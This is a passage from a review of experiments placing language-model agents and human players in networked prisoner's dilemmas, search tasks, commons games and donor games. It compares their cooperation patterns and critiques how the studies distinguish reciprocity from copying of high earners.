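With two neighbours per agent (k = 2) and a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 6, GPT-4 cooperated more when its neighbours changed every round than when they stayed the same, the opposite of the human pattern. Conditional reciprocity could explain this if the agents knew about the reshuffling, because someone who defected last round is probably not a neighbour in the next one, which leaves less reason to retaliate. But an agent that only looks at how many of its last neighbours cooperated would respond the same way whether or not its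 neighbours changed. Han and colleagues did not test what caused the difference.

In the shorter games, GPT-4 cooperated a lot on the sparsest rings, especially when b/c exceeded k, and less as the number of neighbours rose. Han and colleagues contradict themselves when discussing these results. They write that GPT-4 tends to establish cooperation whenever b/c is at least k, and shortly afterwards that neither model responds much to b/c or k. The second statement fits their results for GPT-3.5 but not those for GPT-4.

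In both models, defectors earned significantly more than cooperators, even when b/c was larger than k. Yet defectors remained a minority, making up nearly 40 per cent of the GPT-3.5 population and a smaller share of the GPT-4 population.

The payoffs show what was missing. Let f_C be the average share of a cooperator's neighbours who cooperate, and f_D the same share for a defector. Cooperators earn k(b f_C − c) on average and defectors earn k b f_D, so cooperators keep up only if

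f_C − f_D ≥ c/b

At b/c = 6, cooperators earn as much as defectors only if the share of cooperators among their neighbours is about 17 percentage points higher. Human cooperators came close enough to this threshold that their earnings did not differ significantly from those of defectors. Cooperators among the GPT agents were not clustered enough to match defectors' earnings.

Cooperation survived in these populations, but it should have eroded if agents had mainly copied whoever earned more. This is evidence against payoff-biased copying as the main force, but it is indirect because agents see their neighbours' earnings rather than the population average, and a cooperator might have defecting neighbours who earn little. Han and colleagues don't report whether an agent was more likely to switch after seeing a neighbour earn more.

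### When cooperating neighbours turn to defection

Han and colleagues also controlled a single agent's neighbours directly, which is a much better way to find out what the agent responds to. In a 25-round game, all four neighbours cooperated for the first five rounds. From round six, one, two or three of them defected, depending on the version. The researchers ran each version ten times with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral.

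When all four neighbours cooperated, Claude and GPT-4 cooperated at high rates, and GPT-3.5 and Mixtral did so about half the time. All four models began to cooperate less when one neighbour defected. When three defected, Claude and GPT-4 almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-3.5 and Mixtral cooperated less than half the time.

The same paper concludes that agents respond less than people do to the behaviour of others and often settle into cycles of their own making. This is hard to reconcile with a fall from high cooperation to almost none, which is a very strong response. The discussion and results sections also describe the test differently. In the discussion, GPT-4 and the Mistral model adapt to defectors, while the other models, which would include Claude, keep playing at random.

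Distinguishing between responses to neighbours and responses to network structure resolves part of the conflict. An agent that cooperates when most of its neighbours have cooperated will react strongly to defectors, but it has no reason to behave differently on a fixed ring than in a reshuffled group with the same number of cooperators. According to the abstract, the agents do not adjust to network structure or to changing social contexts. The ring experiments support the claim about network structure for GPT-3.5, but if the results section is right, the controlled test contradicts the claim about social contexts for Claude and GPT-4.

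However, the test does not establish that Claude and GPT-4 are reciprocating. If the agent saw its neighbours' totals, as in the main experiment, payoff-biased copying would also lead it to defect in the harshest case, where only one of its four neighbours cooperates. A cooperating agent then earns b − 40, while each of the three defectors receives b from the agent and pays nothing, so all three earn more than it does.

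The mildest case, with one defecting neighbour and three cooperating ones, would be more informative. At b = 60, the agent earns 140, while the defector could have earned from 60 to 240, depending on its other neighbours. Showing the agent a low-earning defector in some runs and a high-earning one in others would separate the two accounts. The defectors also never went back to cooperating, so the test cannot distinguish an agent that forgives from one that never does.

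Both models were told to earn points, and because their neighbours' moves were fixed in advance, defecting earned more points in every round. Both models still cooperated until their neighbours stopped cooperating, so they were not following the instruction literally.

### Moody conditional cooperation

In the other, far larger human experiment, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 people play with the 7, 10 and 0 payoffs described earlier (*Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*). They put 625 people on a 25 × 25 lattice with four neighbours each, and 604 on a heterogeneous network with 2 to 16 neighbours each. Everyone played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours. In a control treatment of 59 rounds, the same people got new neighbours every round.

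With fixed neighbours, cooperation started at around 60 per cent, fell quickly to about 40 and then slowly to about 30. The levels were almost identical on both networks, although simulations with imitating players had led theorists to expect much more cooperation on the heterogeneous one.

The result also conflicts with the ring experiment. These payoffs do not split neatly into a benefit and a cost, so a generalised rule replaces b/c with (T + R − P − S)/(T + P − R − S), which here is 17/3, or 5.67. That exceeds both the four neighbours on the lattice and the average of 3.13 on the heterogeneous network, so cooperation should have held up on both. Rand and colleagues reply that the experiment had only one run per network, and that its participants were high-school students, who may have experimented more. Their rule is consistent with the experiment of Grujić and colleagues, which used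 the same payoffs on a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, more than the 5.67 threshold.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues explain the missing network effect by how people made their decisions. Like Grujić and colleagues before them, they found a mixed population. Some players nearly always cooperated, more of them nearly always defected, and many others followed moody conditional cooperation. Cimini and Sánchez (2014), in *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, write that rule with three numbers. If x is the share of neighbours who cooperated in the last round, then

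probability of cooperating after having cooperated = px + r

probability of cooperating after having defected = q

The "mood" is the player's own last move. Treating q as constant is an approximation. In the large experiment, people who had defected were, if anything, slightly less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated, as if exploiting them.

Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues tested whether the dependence on neighbours could be a coincidence by shuffling the players' positions, as Grujić and colleagues had done, but a million times. The dependence on neighbours vanished, while the dependence on the player's own last move necessarily stayed, because shuffling positions does not change the order of a player's moves. The largest difference in payoff per neighbour that each player could see did not predict the player's next move, although the payoffs were on the screen.

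A player who follows this rule considers only the share of neighbours who cooperated. Two cooperators out of four neighbours have about the same effect as eight out of sixteen, so the shape of the network matters little. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) derives this from a model with the same three types of player, in which the level of cooperation is the same on very different networks and in a well-mixed population.

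The pattern seems solid for people, since Cimini and Sánchez count at least five independent experiments that show it. Its origin is less clear. They simulated players who revised p, q and r under several learning rules. Reinforcement learning produced a stable version of the pattern, but copying neighbours with higher payoffs never did. Under reinforcement learning, players repeated moves whose payoff met or exceeded their aspiration level and avoided the others, without looking at anyone else's payoff.

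### Three rules behind one average

The best-known feature of the human data is a fall in cooperation followed by a plateau, and researchers check whether agents reproduce it. But this curve, like the final level of cooperation, is very weak evidence about the rule the agents follow. Take three populations in which anyone who has just defected cooperates with probability 0.2, and let x again be the share of cooperating neighbours. After cooperating, members of the first population cooperate again with probability 0.3 + 0.4x, members of the second with probability 0.4 whatever their neighbours did, and members of the third with probability 0.5 − 0.4x. All three populations start at 60 per cent cooperation. If every neighbourhood has the same share of cooperators as the whole population, cooperation develops as follows.

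| Response to cooperating neighbours | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More cooperation | 60% | 40% | 31% | 27% | 26% |
| No response | 60% | 32% | 26% | 25% | 25% |
| Less cooperation | 60% | 24% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In a noisy experiment, the averages of the reciprocators in the first population and the exploiters in the third would be indistinguishable from round 4 onwards. Theorists face the same difficulty with people. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits data from this same large experiment with a quite different rule, which weighs selfishness against conformity to a norm.

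To identify the rule, researchers compute a conditional-cooperation curve. For each player and each round after the first, they record the player's previous move, the share of its neighbours who cooperated in the previous round, and the player's current move. They group these observations by previous move and neighbours' share, and the fraction of players in each group who currently cooperate is one point on the curve. On the lattice the share can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so there are five points for players who had cooperated and five for players who had defected. With 625 players and 51 rounds, the ten points are calculated from 31,250 observations, though some neighbourhoods are rare. When cooperation is at 30 per cent, fewer than one player in a hundred would have four cooperating neighbours by chance.

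### Llama 4 in the place of 1,229 people

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues put language models into the same two networks as the human experiment, for the same number of rounds, and used the original sequence of reshuffled links for the control treatment. They called the two moves GREEN and BROWN in the prompts to make the models less likely to recognise a prisoner's dilemma. As in the human experiment, the models saw each neighbour's payoff adjusted for how many neighbours that neighbour had.

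The nine open-weight models behaved very differently on the lattice. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 cooperated the most. Two Llama 3.1 models that others had altered to weaken their safety training behaved differently from the originals. The researchers kept Llama 4 because its behaviour was close to the human average, so that closeness is weak evidence that the agent decides as people do.

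Llama 4's cooperation dropped early and then levelled off, and its curves for the two fixed networks nearly overlapped, as the human curves had. On the lattice, it tracked the general shape of the human curve fairly well (a correlation of 0.61) but the round-to-round changes much less well (0.28). The variation between individual players did not match the human data. The table gives the average share of rounds in which a player cooperated, with the standard deviation across players in brackets.

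| Network | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed neighbours | 0.368 (0.170) | 0.291 (0.069) |
| Heterogeneous, fixed neighbours | 0.405 (0.158) | 0.314 (0.148) |
| Lattice, new neighbours each round | 0.292 (0.209) | 0.238 (0.047) |
| Heterogeneous, new neighbours each round | 0.322 (0.209) | 0.361 (0.089) |

If 625 identical players each cooperated independently with probability 0.291 in every round, chance alone would give their cooperation rates a standard deviation of about 0.064 after 51 rounds. Llama 4's was only slightly higher, at 0.069, so its agents on the lattice were practically interchangeable. People's cooperation rates varied about two and a half times as much as chance would explain.

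Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also compare the human distribution with that of simulated players who choose at random, at the average human rate. The random players match the human distribution about as closely as the best lattice simulation does, and the researchers conclude that chance can largely explain how people on the lattice differed. The standard deviations suggest otherwise, because chance accounts for about 0.07 of the human figure of 0.170. The comparison mostly shows that the simulation matches people no better than random choice does.

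The narrow spread is not surprising, because every agent is the same model with nearly the same prompt. Different sampling temperatures, which control how random a model's replies are, did not widen it, and neither did short backstories. Qwen3's spread was also narrow. Llama 4 comes close to the human spread only on the heterogeneous network with fixed neighbours, where some agents' prompts describe two neighbours and others sixteen. The variety there may therefore come from the network and not from the agents. Among people, the number of neighbours had no clear effect on cooperation.

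The last row of the table resembles the result for GPT-4 on the ring. On the heterogeneous network, Llama 4 cooperated more with changing neighbours than with fixed ones, while people cooperated less. Some of the human decline may be due to experience, though, because the same people played both treatments in sequence, while the agents carried nothing over from one treatment to the next.

### Agents without moods

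The conditional-cooperation curves of humans and agents differ even more. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measure the difference as a root-mean-square error, which is roughly the typical gap between corresponding points. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the error was 0.397 for players who had just cooperated and 0.237 for those who had just defected. The first figure is a large gap, about 40 percentage points in the probability of cooperating.

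Other figures from the same experiment show whether agents cooperated too much or too little, which these errors do not. On the lattice, people repeated their previous move 64.0 per cent of the time and agents 57.9 per cent, so agents switched 42.1 per cent of the time. Because cooperation was roughly steady for most of the game, switches to and from cooperation were about equally common, at about 21 per cent of moves each. Since agents cooperated in only 29 per cent of rounds, they must have switched to defection after about 72 per cent of their cooperative moves.

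| Estimated chance of cooperating on the lattice | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| After having cooperated | about 51% | about 28% |
| After having defected | about 28% | about 30% |

On average, Llama 4's own last move made almost no difference to its next one, whereas people were nearly twice as likely to cooperate after cooperating as after defecting. The agents therefore lack the "mood" in moody conditional cooperation, which is the influence of a player's own last move. After defecting, they cooperated almost exactly as often as people did. Their overall average was lower because they were much less likely to cooperate twice in a row.

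In most conditions, the agents' moves depended on what their neighbours had done, often more steeply than people's did. On the lattice, the curve for agents who had just defected sloped the opposite way from the human one. People who had defected were, if anything, less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours cooperated, so the opposite slope would mean that agents who had defected were more likely to return to cooperation in that situation. That is closer to simple conditional reciprocity than to what people do. It could also be payoff-biased copying, because a neighbour who cooperates among other cooperators earns well, and the agents could see this. The curves sort moves only by the neighbours' actions, so they cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

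The prompt may also have contributed. The first message contains the payoff table, but later messages list only the last round's moves and payoffs. The description of the simulation does not make clear whether agents could still see the first message. An agent that no longer had the table would have to infer each colour's payoffs from its neighbours' results.

### What random agents change

The organisers of the human experiment suspected that some participants played without a stable strategy. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues therefore replaced 20 per cent of the Llama 4 agents with a program that cooperates or defects with equal probability. On the lattice with fixed neighbours, the correlation with the human curve rose from 0.61 to 0.69, and the correlation of round-to-round changes rose from 0.28 to 0.47. The distribution of individual cooperation also moved closer to the human one. The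 error fell from 0.397 to 0.255 after cooperation and from 0.237 to 0.180 after defection. But the gap between the average curves grew slightly, from 0.098 to 0.109.

Most of the improvement after cooperation comes from including the random agents' moves in the average. A random agent cooperates half the time and a Llama 4 agent about 29 per cent of the time, so random agents that make up 20 per cent of the population supply about 30 per cent of all cooperative moves. They cooperate again with probability 0.5, very close to the human figure of 51 per cent. If the Llama 4 agents did not change their behaviour, the error would therefore fall by about 30 per cent, to 0.28, which is not far above the reported 0.255.

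The results for larger shares of random agents confirm this. The error after cooperation keeps falling as the researchers add more random agents, down to 0.035 when they make up 90 per cent of the population. At that share, almost no agents are responding to their neighbours, and the average curve fits the human one worse than Llama 4 did alone. The researchers warn against treating the mixture as a correction that makes the agents human-like. They added the random agents themselves, so a better fit for the mixed population is not evidence of how a language model revises its strategy.

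Neither replication covers the newest closed models. Han and colleagues describe their agents as those of 2024, and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used only open-weight models. This gap matters because newer models differed widely in Affonso's games with a single partner. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever returned cooperation in those games, so copies of it on a lattice would presumably defect almost from the start. Claude Opus 4.6 usually returned cooperation, but copies of it are harder to predict because their choices would depend on how many of their four neighbours must cooperate before they do too.

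## Do agents copy others who earn more?

Llama 4's moves on the lattice could reflect either reciprocity or copying successful neighbours. Results from earlier experiments with people were ambiguous in the same way.

### Human data that fit both accounts

*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues, 2010) measures how people copy others. The study placed 400 biology students in groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice whose edges wrapped around so that everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 they changed every round. A player earned 40 cents from each neighbour for defecting against a cooperator, 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection and nothing for cooperating with a defector. After each round, players saw their neighbours' moves and earnings.

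In the groups with fixed neighbours, 62 per cent of players at first followed "imitate the best", which means copying the move of whoever earned most in the neighbourhood, oneself included. The share of choices that broke this rule fell by about 4 per cent per round, from 38 per cent to roughly 15 per cent by the end. Traulsen and colleagues also fitted the Fermi rule to the gap between a player's earnings and those of the best-earning neighbour who had made the opposite move. They estimated β at 1.20. If the gap is in euros, a player would switch with probability 0.65 when that neighbour had earned 50 cents more, and 0.35 when the neighbour had earned 50 cents less.

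The 62 per cent figure overstates how much people copied, because a random choice between two moves agrees with the rule half the time. If 38 per cent of choices broke the rule by chance, another 38 per cent followed it by chance, which leaves 24 per cent for actual copying. A simulation by Traulsen and colleagues that used this split reproduced the average level of cooperation well. Players also changed moves when they had nobody to copy. Defectors surrounded by four defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by four cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, although the second figure comes from only 45 cases.

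In 2014, Grujić and others published a comparative analysis of spatial prisoner's dilemma experiments, subtitled "Conditional cooperation and payoff irrelevance" in the reference list of *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018). The analysis appears to conflict with the finding that people switched more often when a neighbour had earned more.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, including Traulsen, provide most of the answer in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012), which reanalyses the students' data. They point out that the top earner in a neighbourhood was nearly always a defector. With the same number of cooperating neighbours, a defector earned 40 cents more than a cooperator. Each cooperating neighbour was worth 30 cents, so a cooperator needed at least two more of them than a defector had to earn more. Anyone who defected,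 for whatever reason, therefore seemed to be copying the top earner. About 75 per cent of moves matched the top earner's, almost exactly the share of moves that were defections.

Grujić, Röhl and colleagues then shuffled the neighbourhoods 10,000 times and found slightly more apparent copying in the real data than in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant, but it does not show that people responded to earnings. Shuffling breaks every link between players and their neighbours, so the same difference could appear if people reacted only to their neighbours' moves.

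The same students also showed moody conditional cooperation. After defecting, they were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbours had cooperated. Someone who behaves this way without looking at anyone's earnings will still appear to copy success, because a player's own earnings rise with the number of cooperating neighbours. The table shows the gap between the player's earnings and those of a defecting neighbour who earned 1.00 euro and a cooperating neighbour who earned 0.60.

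| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperator earns | Gap to the defecting neighbour | Defector earns | Gap to the cooperating neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.70 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.60 | +0.40 | 1.00 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 | +0.10 | 1.30 | −0.70 |

As more neighbours cooperate, moody cooperators switch to defection less often, and the payoff gap in favour of switching shrinks. Moody defectors also switch to cooperation less often, and their gap becomes more negative. In both cases, switching rises with the gap, as under the Fermi rule. Earnings can therefore predict people's moves quite well and still add nothing once their neighbours' moves are known. Both papers fitted the payoff gap and the number of cooperating neighbours in separate models, so their estimates do not show how much earnings add to a prediction based on neighbours' moves.

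Two experiments described earlier give more direct evidence on that question. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues found that visible payoff differences did not predict people's next moves, while Grujić and Lenaerts found signs of copying in the group that could see earnings. People probably copy higher earners a little when they can see others' earnings, but far less than the 62 per cent figure suggests.

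### Sixteen agents searching for a peak

The most detailed study of copying among language-model agents uses a search task rather than a social dilemma. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeats an experiment with human volunteers that Mason and Watts published in 2012. Sixteen agents search a grid of 101 × 101 cells for 15 rounds. Each cell has a hidden value between 0 and 100, and only one peak reaches 100. In each round, every agent picks a cell, earns its value, and then sees the full record of its own choices and payoffs and those of three neighbours.

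In the search task, an agent's payoff depends only on the cell it picks, and two agents on the same cell both receive its full value. An agent that copies a neighbour's cell is therefore certain to earn what the neighbour earned there. Copying a neighbour's move in a prisoner's dilemma does not guarantee the same payoff, because a cooperator's earnings depend on who its neighbours are. The search task thus favours payoff-biased copying about as much as a task can, and copying there would not show that agents copy in a dilemma.

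All the language-model agents were copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, prompted to maximise the sum of their own payoffs. He and colleagues used the eight networks of the original experiment. Every agent has three neighbours in each network, but the average number of links separating two agents ranges from 2.20 to 3.87. They generated 60 landscapes of varying difficulty and ran each type of agent on every combination of network and landscape, for 480 games per type. For comparison, they included agents that chose cells at random and two kinds of Bayesian optimiser, programs that fit a smooth surface to all the payoffs available to them and pick the most promising cell, allowing for uncertainty. They also used data from 232 of the human games.

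With the default prompt, the agents chose the exact centre of the grid in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. He and colleagues suggest that the model did not take into account where the other agents would start, but note that it may simply favour midpoints. When all the agents in a group start on the same cell, the group learns only that cell's value in the first round. In a second version, the researchers added a sentence to the first prompt telling the agent to pick its first cell at random.

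| Type of player | Moves counted as copying | Correlation between copying and earnings | Average payoff in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, default prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 84–91 |
| Agents, randomised start | 86% | 0.42 | 93–97 |
| Bayesian optimisers | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 97–100 |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | not comparable |

The payoff ranges cover the three levels of difficulty. Random agents averaged 39 to 47. The human payoffs are not comparable because people searched different landscapes.

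The added sentence raised the average payoff over the whole game by 9.44 points. By comparison, the best and worst of the eight networks differed by less than 3 points for every type of artificial agent. People had earned more on networks with shorter paths, and so did agents with a randomised start, which lost about 1.4 points for each additional link in the average path. For default agents, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. By the last round, network shape no longer mattered for any of the artificial agents because nearly all of them had gathered in one place.

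He and colleagues do not claim that prompts generally matter more than networks. Showing that would require an experiment that varies several features of both. Every agent in their networks also has three neighbours, so the result does not show what would happen if some agents had two neighbours and others sixteen.

### Copying a position or copying success

He and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly copied positions and paid little attention to what those positions had earned. Their evidence is that copying and earnings were only weakly correlated among default agents, whereas the Bayesian optimisers who copied most also earned the most.

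A correlation between how often agents copy and how much they earn does not show whom they copy. Suppose every agent in two groups copies its highest-earning neighbour in 12 of 14 rounds, but one group happens to gather on the peak worth 100 and the other on a lower peak worth 80. Both groups copied high earners equally often, so copying explains none of the difference in their earnings. This may well have happened among the default agents, because their groups found a cell worth at least 99 in only 25 to 54 per cent of games, depending on difficulty, compared with 91 to 99 per cent for the optimisers.

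A high correlation between payoff and copying rate does not show that players copy success, because the optimisers have the highest correlations and no rule for copying anyone. They choose cells that look promising given everything they have seen, and once a group has found the peak, most of those cells are near a neighbour's. An agent that reaches the peak early and stays there therefore has both a high payoff and a high copying rate.

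The measure of copying adds to the problem. It counts any choice within three cells of any neighbour's previous choice, whatever that neighbour had earned. Accidental matches are rare at the start, because a circle of that radius contains only 29 cells and a random guess falls near one of three scattered neighbours less than 1 per cent of the time. But by the last round the artificial agents were on average only two to three cells apart, so an agent that ignored its neighbours and returned to its own best cell would usually have counted as a copier. Human groups stayed about ten cells apart, which lowers their copying rate even if they were just as inclined to copy. The measure raised the rate for default agents, because they all started at the centre and any small second step counted as copying.

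The payoffs suggest that the agents paid some attention to success. The groups with a randomised start began far apart and ended within two or three cells of each other, at payoffs of 93 to 97. If agents had moved towards neighbours regardless of payoff, they would often have left good cells for bad ones, and the groups would probably have gathered where payoffs were much lower. Either the agents preferred high-earning neighbours, or they used everyone's results to work out which cells paid most, as the optimisers do.

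A better test would count how often an agent moved next to the neighbour that had earned the most, using only moves in which the agent left its previous area while its three neighbours were far apart. If payoffs did not matter, this would happen in about a third of the moves that ended near a neighbour. He et al. have published their data, so anyone could run this test. The agents also had to state the payoff they expected from each choice, which would help show whether they moved to a neighbour's cell because they expected to do well there.

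### Fishing from a shared lake

In a social dilemma, copying high earners can do harm. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated ten villagers who fish from one lake. Whoever fishes more catches more, but if everyone fishes more, the fish run out. They ran the game with simple rule-based agents and with language-model agents.

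A rule-based agent occasionally meets another at random and, with a probability given by the Fermi rule, copies its fishing effort, its readiness to monitor others and its belief about the right catch. The experimenters built this copying in, so it is not evidence of what agents choose to do. They left the rule out for language-model agents. The prompt describes each villager's effort and total payoff, and the agent then chooses its effort, rewrites its personal strategy and proposes a community policy. The villagers vote on the proposals, and the winning text goes into everyone's next prompt. Unlike agents in the donor game, these agents do not receive the strategies of top scorers.

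Gupta and colleagues removed each source of information to test what it contributed. They counted the rounds, up to 50, before the stock collapsed or the first villager starved.

| Information available to agents | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither other villagers' outcomes nor a voted policy | 16.2 |
| Other villagers' outcomes only | 17.6 |
| Voted policy only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

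The last figure follows from the average of 21.0 that Gupta and colleagues report across all four conditions, which had equal numbers of runs. Seeing others' outcomes barely helped villages without a vote and made villages with a vote collapse sooner. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents may imitate whoever earns the most in the short term, which would be a destructive form of payoff-biased copying.

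Survival times cannot show that agents copy higher earners, because they do not show whose behaviour an agent adopted. An agent that reciprocates will also fish more when it sees others overfishing, whatever they earn, and the lake will empty just as quickly. Removing the information about other villagers hides both their effort and their payoffs, so that comparison cannot distinguish copying from reciprocity. Because effort is a number between 0 and 1, the researchers could check whether an agent's effort moves more towards the richest villager's than towards the village average.

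One difference between rule-based and language-model agents does count against strong copying. When fish grew back quickly, rule-based villages with a mix of selfish and altruistic villagers usually lasted longest, because copying could spread whichever behaviour worked. Mixed villages of language-model agents had no consistent advantage. Gupta and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of a copying rule and partly to agents sticking closely to the norm in their first prompt, such as preserving the lake for future generations. In the ring experiment discussed earlier, cooperators also persisted among GPT agents despite earning less than defectors, which strong copying would have made unlikely.

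### Choosing a rule without playing the game

Another way to find out whom a model would copy is to ask it, as Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) did at the end of *When groups attract*, a theoretical study of public goods games. In these games, group members may contribute to a pool that is multiplied and shared equally. In the theory, each player belongs to several groups and chooses whom to copy in two steps, first a group and then a member of it. Payoffs affect only the choice of member under the individual-biased rule, only the choice of group under the group-biased rule, and both choices under a third rule.

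The distinction matters because the same earnings can favour opposite moves. Take two groups of four in which each cooperator contributes 1 and the pool is doubled and shared equally. The first group has three cooperators, who earn 0.5 each, and a defector, who earns 1.5. The second has one cooperator, who earns −0.5, and three defectors, who earn 0.5 each. Defectors earn the most in both groups, so a player who copies a top earner will defect. But the first group earns 0.75 on average and the second only 0.25, so a player who prefers the richer group and then copies a random member will usually copy a cooperator. Accordingly, the group-biased rule promoted cooperation most in Wang and colleagues' calculations.

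They then showed models from six families two of the three rules at a time: gpt-oss-120b, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Mistral Medium, Gemma 3 and a small Llama 3.2. On average the models preferred the combined rule, which uses payoffs in both steps, and slightly preferred the individual-biased rule to the group-biased one. Telling a model that it was a contributor in the game strengthened its preference for the combined rule. In a further test, models assigned an "individual-oriented" identity chose to contribute less often than those whose identity mentioned the group.

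The models only stated a choice of rule, and none had to follow the rule it picked. A model can answer a question about a game correctly and then play as if it had not, as GPT-4 did in the Battle of the Sexes. The options were also too narrow to show whether agents copy others who earn more. All three rules copy on the basis of payoffs, so a model that would rather return cooperation or ignore others had no such option. Models may have favored the combined rule simply because a description that mentions two kinds of information sounds more thorough.

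The 300 comparisons per model and context are not 300 independent observations. Wang and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same reply whenever it receives the same prompt. Three pairs of rules in two orders make six prompts, so unless the wording varied in some other way, most of the 300 replies were repetitions.

One of the six models, gpt-oss-120b, also searched the grid in the study by He and colleagues. Researchers could therefore ask it which neighbour it would follow and compare its answer with the neighbour it follows when it plays.

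### Changing earnings while moves stay the same

None of these studies of language models changes the earnings an agent sees while keeping its neighbours' moves fixed. Researchers can get part of the way with the data they already have, because a neighbour's earnings also depend on players two links away, whose moves the agent doesn't see. Two neighbours who both cooperated may have earned very different amounts. Using only rounds in which an agent had both cooperating and defecting neighbours, one could fit

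log-odds of cooperating = a + b × own last move + c × number of cooperating neighbours + d × (best cooperating neighbour's earnings − best defecting neighbour's earnings)

Payoff-biased copying predicts a positive d, and conditional reciprocity predicts a positive c. To allow for moods, the regression should estimate c separately after an agent cooperates and after it defects. The 625 Llama 4 agents on the lattice made more than 30,000 moves that could be used in such a regression. A positive d would not be conclusive evidence of copying, though, because agents that use their neighbours' earnings to predict their next moves could also produce one.

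An experiment can deal with this by controlling both what the neighbours contribute and what they appear to earn. Suri and Watts (2011) controlled contributions in a study with human players, *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. They had a computer play four positions in each network and contribute either the full 10 points or nothing in every round, to see how the people around them reacted. With language models, the program can set the displayed earnings as well.

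Suppose an agent on the lattice defected in the last round while two of its four neighbours cooperated. With the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 used earlier, it earned 20. The agent receives one of two histories.

| | Each cooperating neighbour earned | Each defecting neighbour earned |
|---|---|---|
| History A | 21 | 10 |
| History B | 7 | 30 |

Both histories are possible under the rules if the two cooperators are on adjacent sides of the agent, such as north and east. An agent that copies the best earner would cooperate after A and defect after B. Under the Fermi rule with β = 0.1, it would cooperate 26 per cent of the time after A and 11 per cent after B. About a hundred replies to each history would usually be enough to detect such a difference. A reciprocator would act the same way after both histories, because the moves are identical.

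The prompt could weaken the link between earnings and predictions by telling the agent that it will have four new neighbours in the next round, which makes the old neighbours' likely choices irrelevant. Earnings could still indicate how common cooperation is in the population, but the two histories match on this because in each, eight of the neighbours' twelve other links lead to cooperators. The prompt should also repeat the payoff table so that the agent doesn't need to infer the payoffs from its neighbours' earnings.

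## What changes between generations in the donor game?

In the experiments described so far, the same agents played throughout. In donor-game experiments, the experimenter replaces the lowest earners after each game, and the newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran this design with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the results show how 2024 models behaved.

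### Helping those who helped others

In the basic donor game, a donor can give a recipient a benefit b at a smaller cost c to itself. Partners change every round, so the recipient cannot return the favour. Giving may still benefit the donor if other players learn of it and treat the donor better later. Indirect reciprocity means helping people because they have helped others. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that indirect reciprocity relies on a group's collective memory, whereas direct reciprocity relies on each player's memory of a particular partner.

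The simplest rule of this kind is image scoring. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* describes it as judging donors by whether they gave, regardless of the recipient's reputation. In the strictest version, only the donor's last act counts, so a single mistake can start a chain of refusals. Suppose everyone gives to players whose last act was a gift and refuses all others. Ben means to give but refuses by accident. Carla then refuses Ben, Dan refuses Carla because she refused Ben, and somebody else refuses Dan. If players alternate between donor and recipient, one mistake causes one refusal in every later round, and each new mistake adds another. Two tit-for-tat players similarly keep retaliating after an accidental defection.

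Image scoring has a second weakness. While everyone cooperates, players who give to anybody earn as much as those who check reputations, so unconditional givers can become common. Players who never give can then exploit them.

The usual remedy is second-order information, which shows how a donor's recipient had behaved. If Dan knows that the person Carla refused had also refused someone, he can treat her refusal as justified and give to her, which ends the chain. Theorists have identified eight norms, the "leading eight", that keep cooperation stable despite errors. Vallinder and Hughes note that all eight let a donor in good standing refuse a recipient in bad standing without harming the donor's reputation. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* also argues that cooperation needs second-order information.

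### Twelve agents, ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes started each run with 12 copies of one model. Before the first round, each agent read the rules and wrote a one-sentence strategy. The agents then played 12 rounds in random pairs, alternating between donor and recipient. Each agent began with 10 units. A donor could give up any part of what it held, and the recipient received twice that amount. The system prompt set the goal of having as many units as possible after the final round and mentioned that the best-performing half would survive, but it did not give the number of rounds.

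Donors saw a trace of up to three earlier donations. In round 4, a donor paired with A would read what share of their resources A gave to B in round 3, B gave to C in round 2 and C gave to D in round 1. The donor also saw how many units A held, but learned nothing about A's other donations. Vallinder and Hughes chose this trace as the least information that would allow a norm of justified punishment.

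They write that no agent meets the same partner twice, but this cannot be true of the game they describe. Because roles alternate, the six agents that donate in odd rounds meet only the other six, so over 12 rounds each agent meets each of its possible partners twice on average. Agents still have little opportunity for direct reciprocity, since the donation prompt contains no record of the donor's own past encounters.

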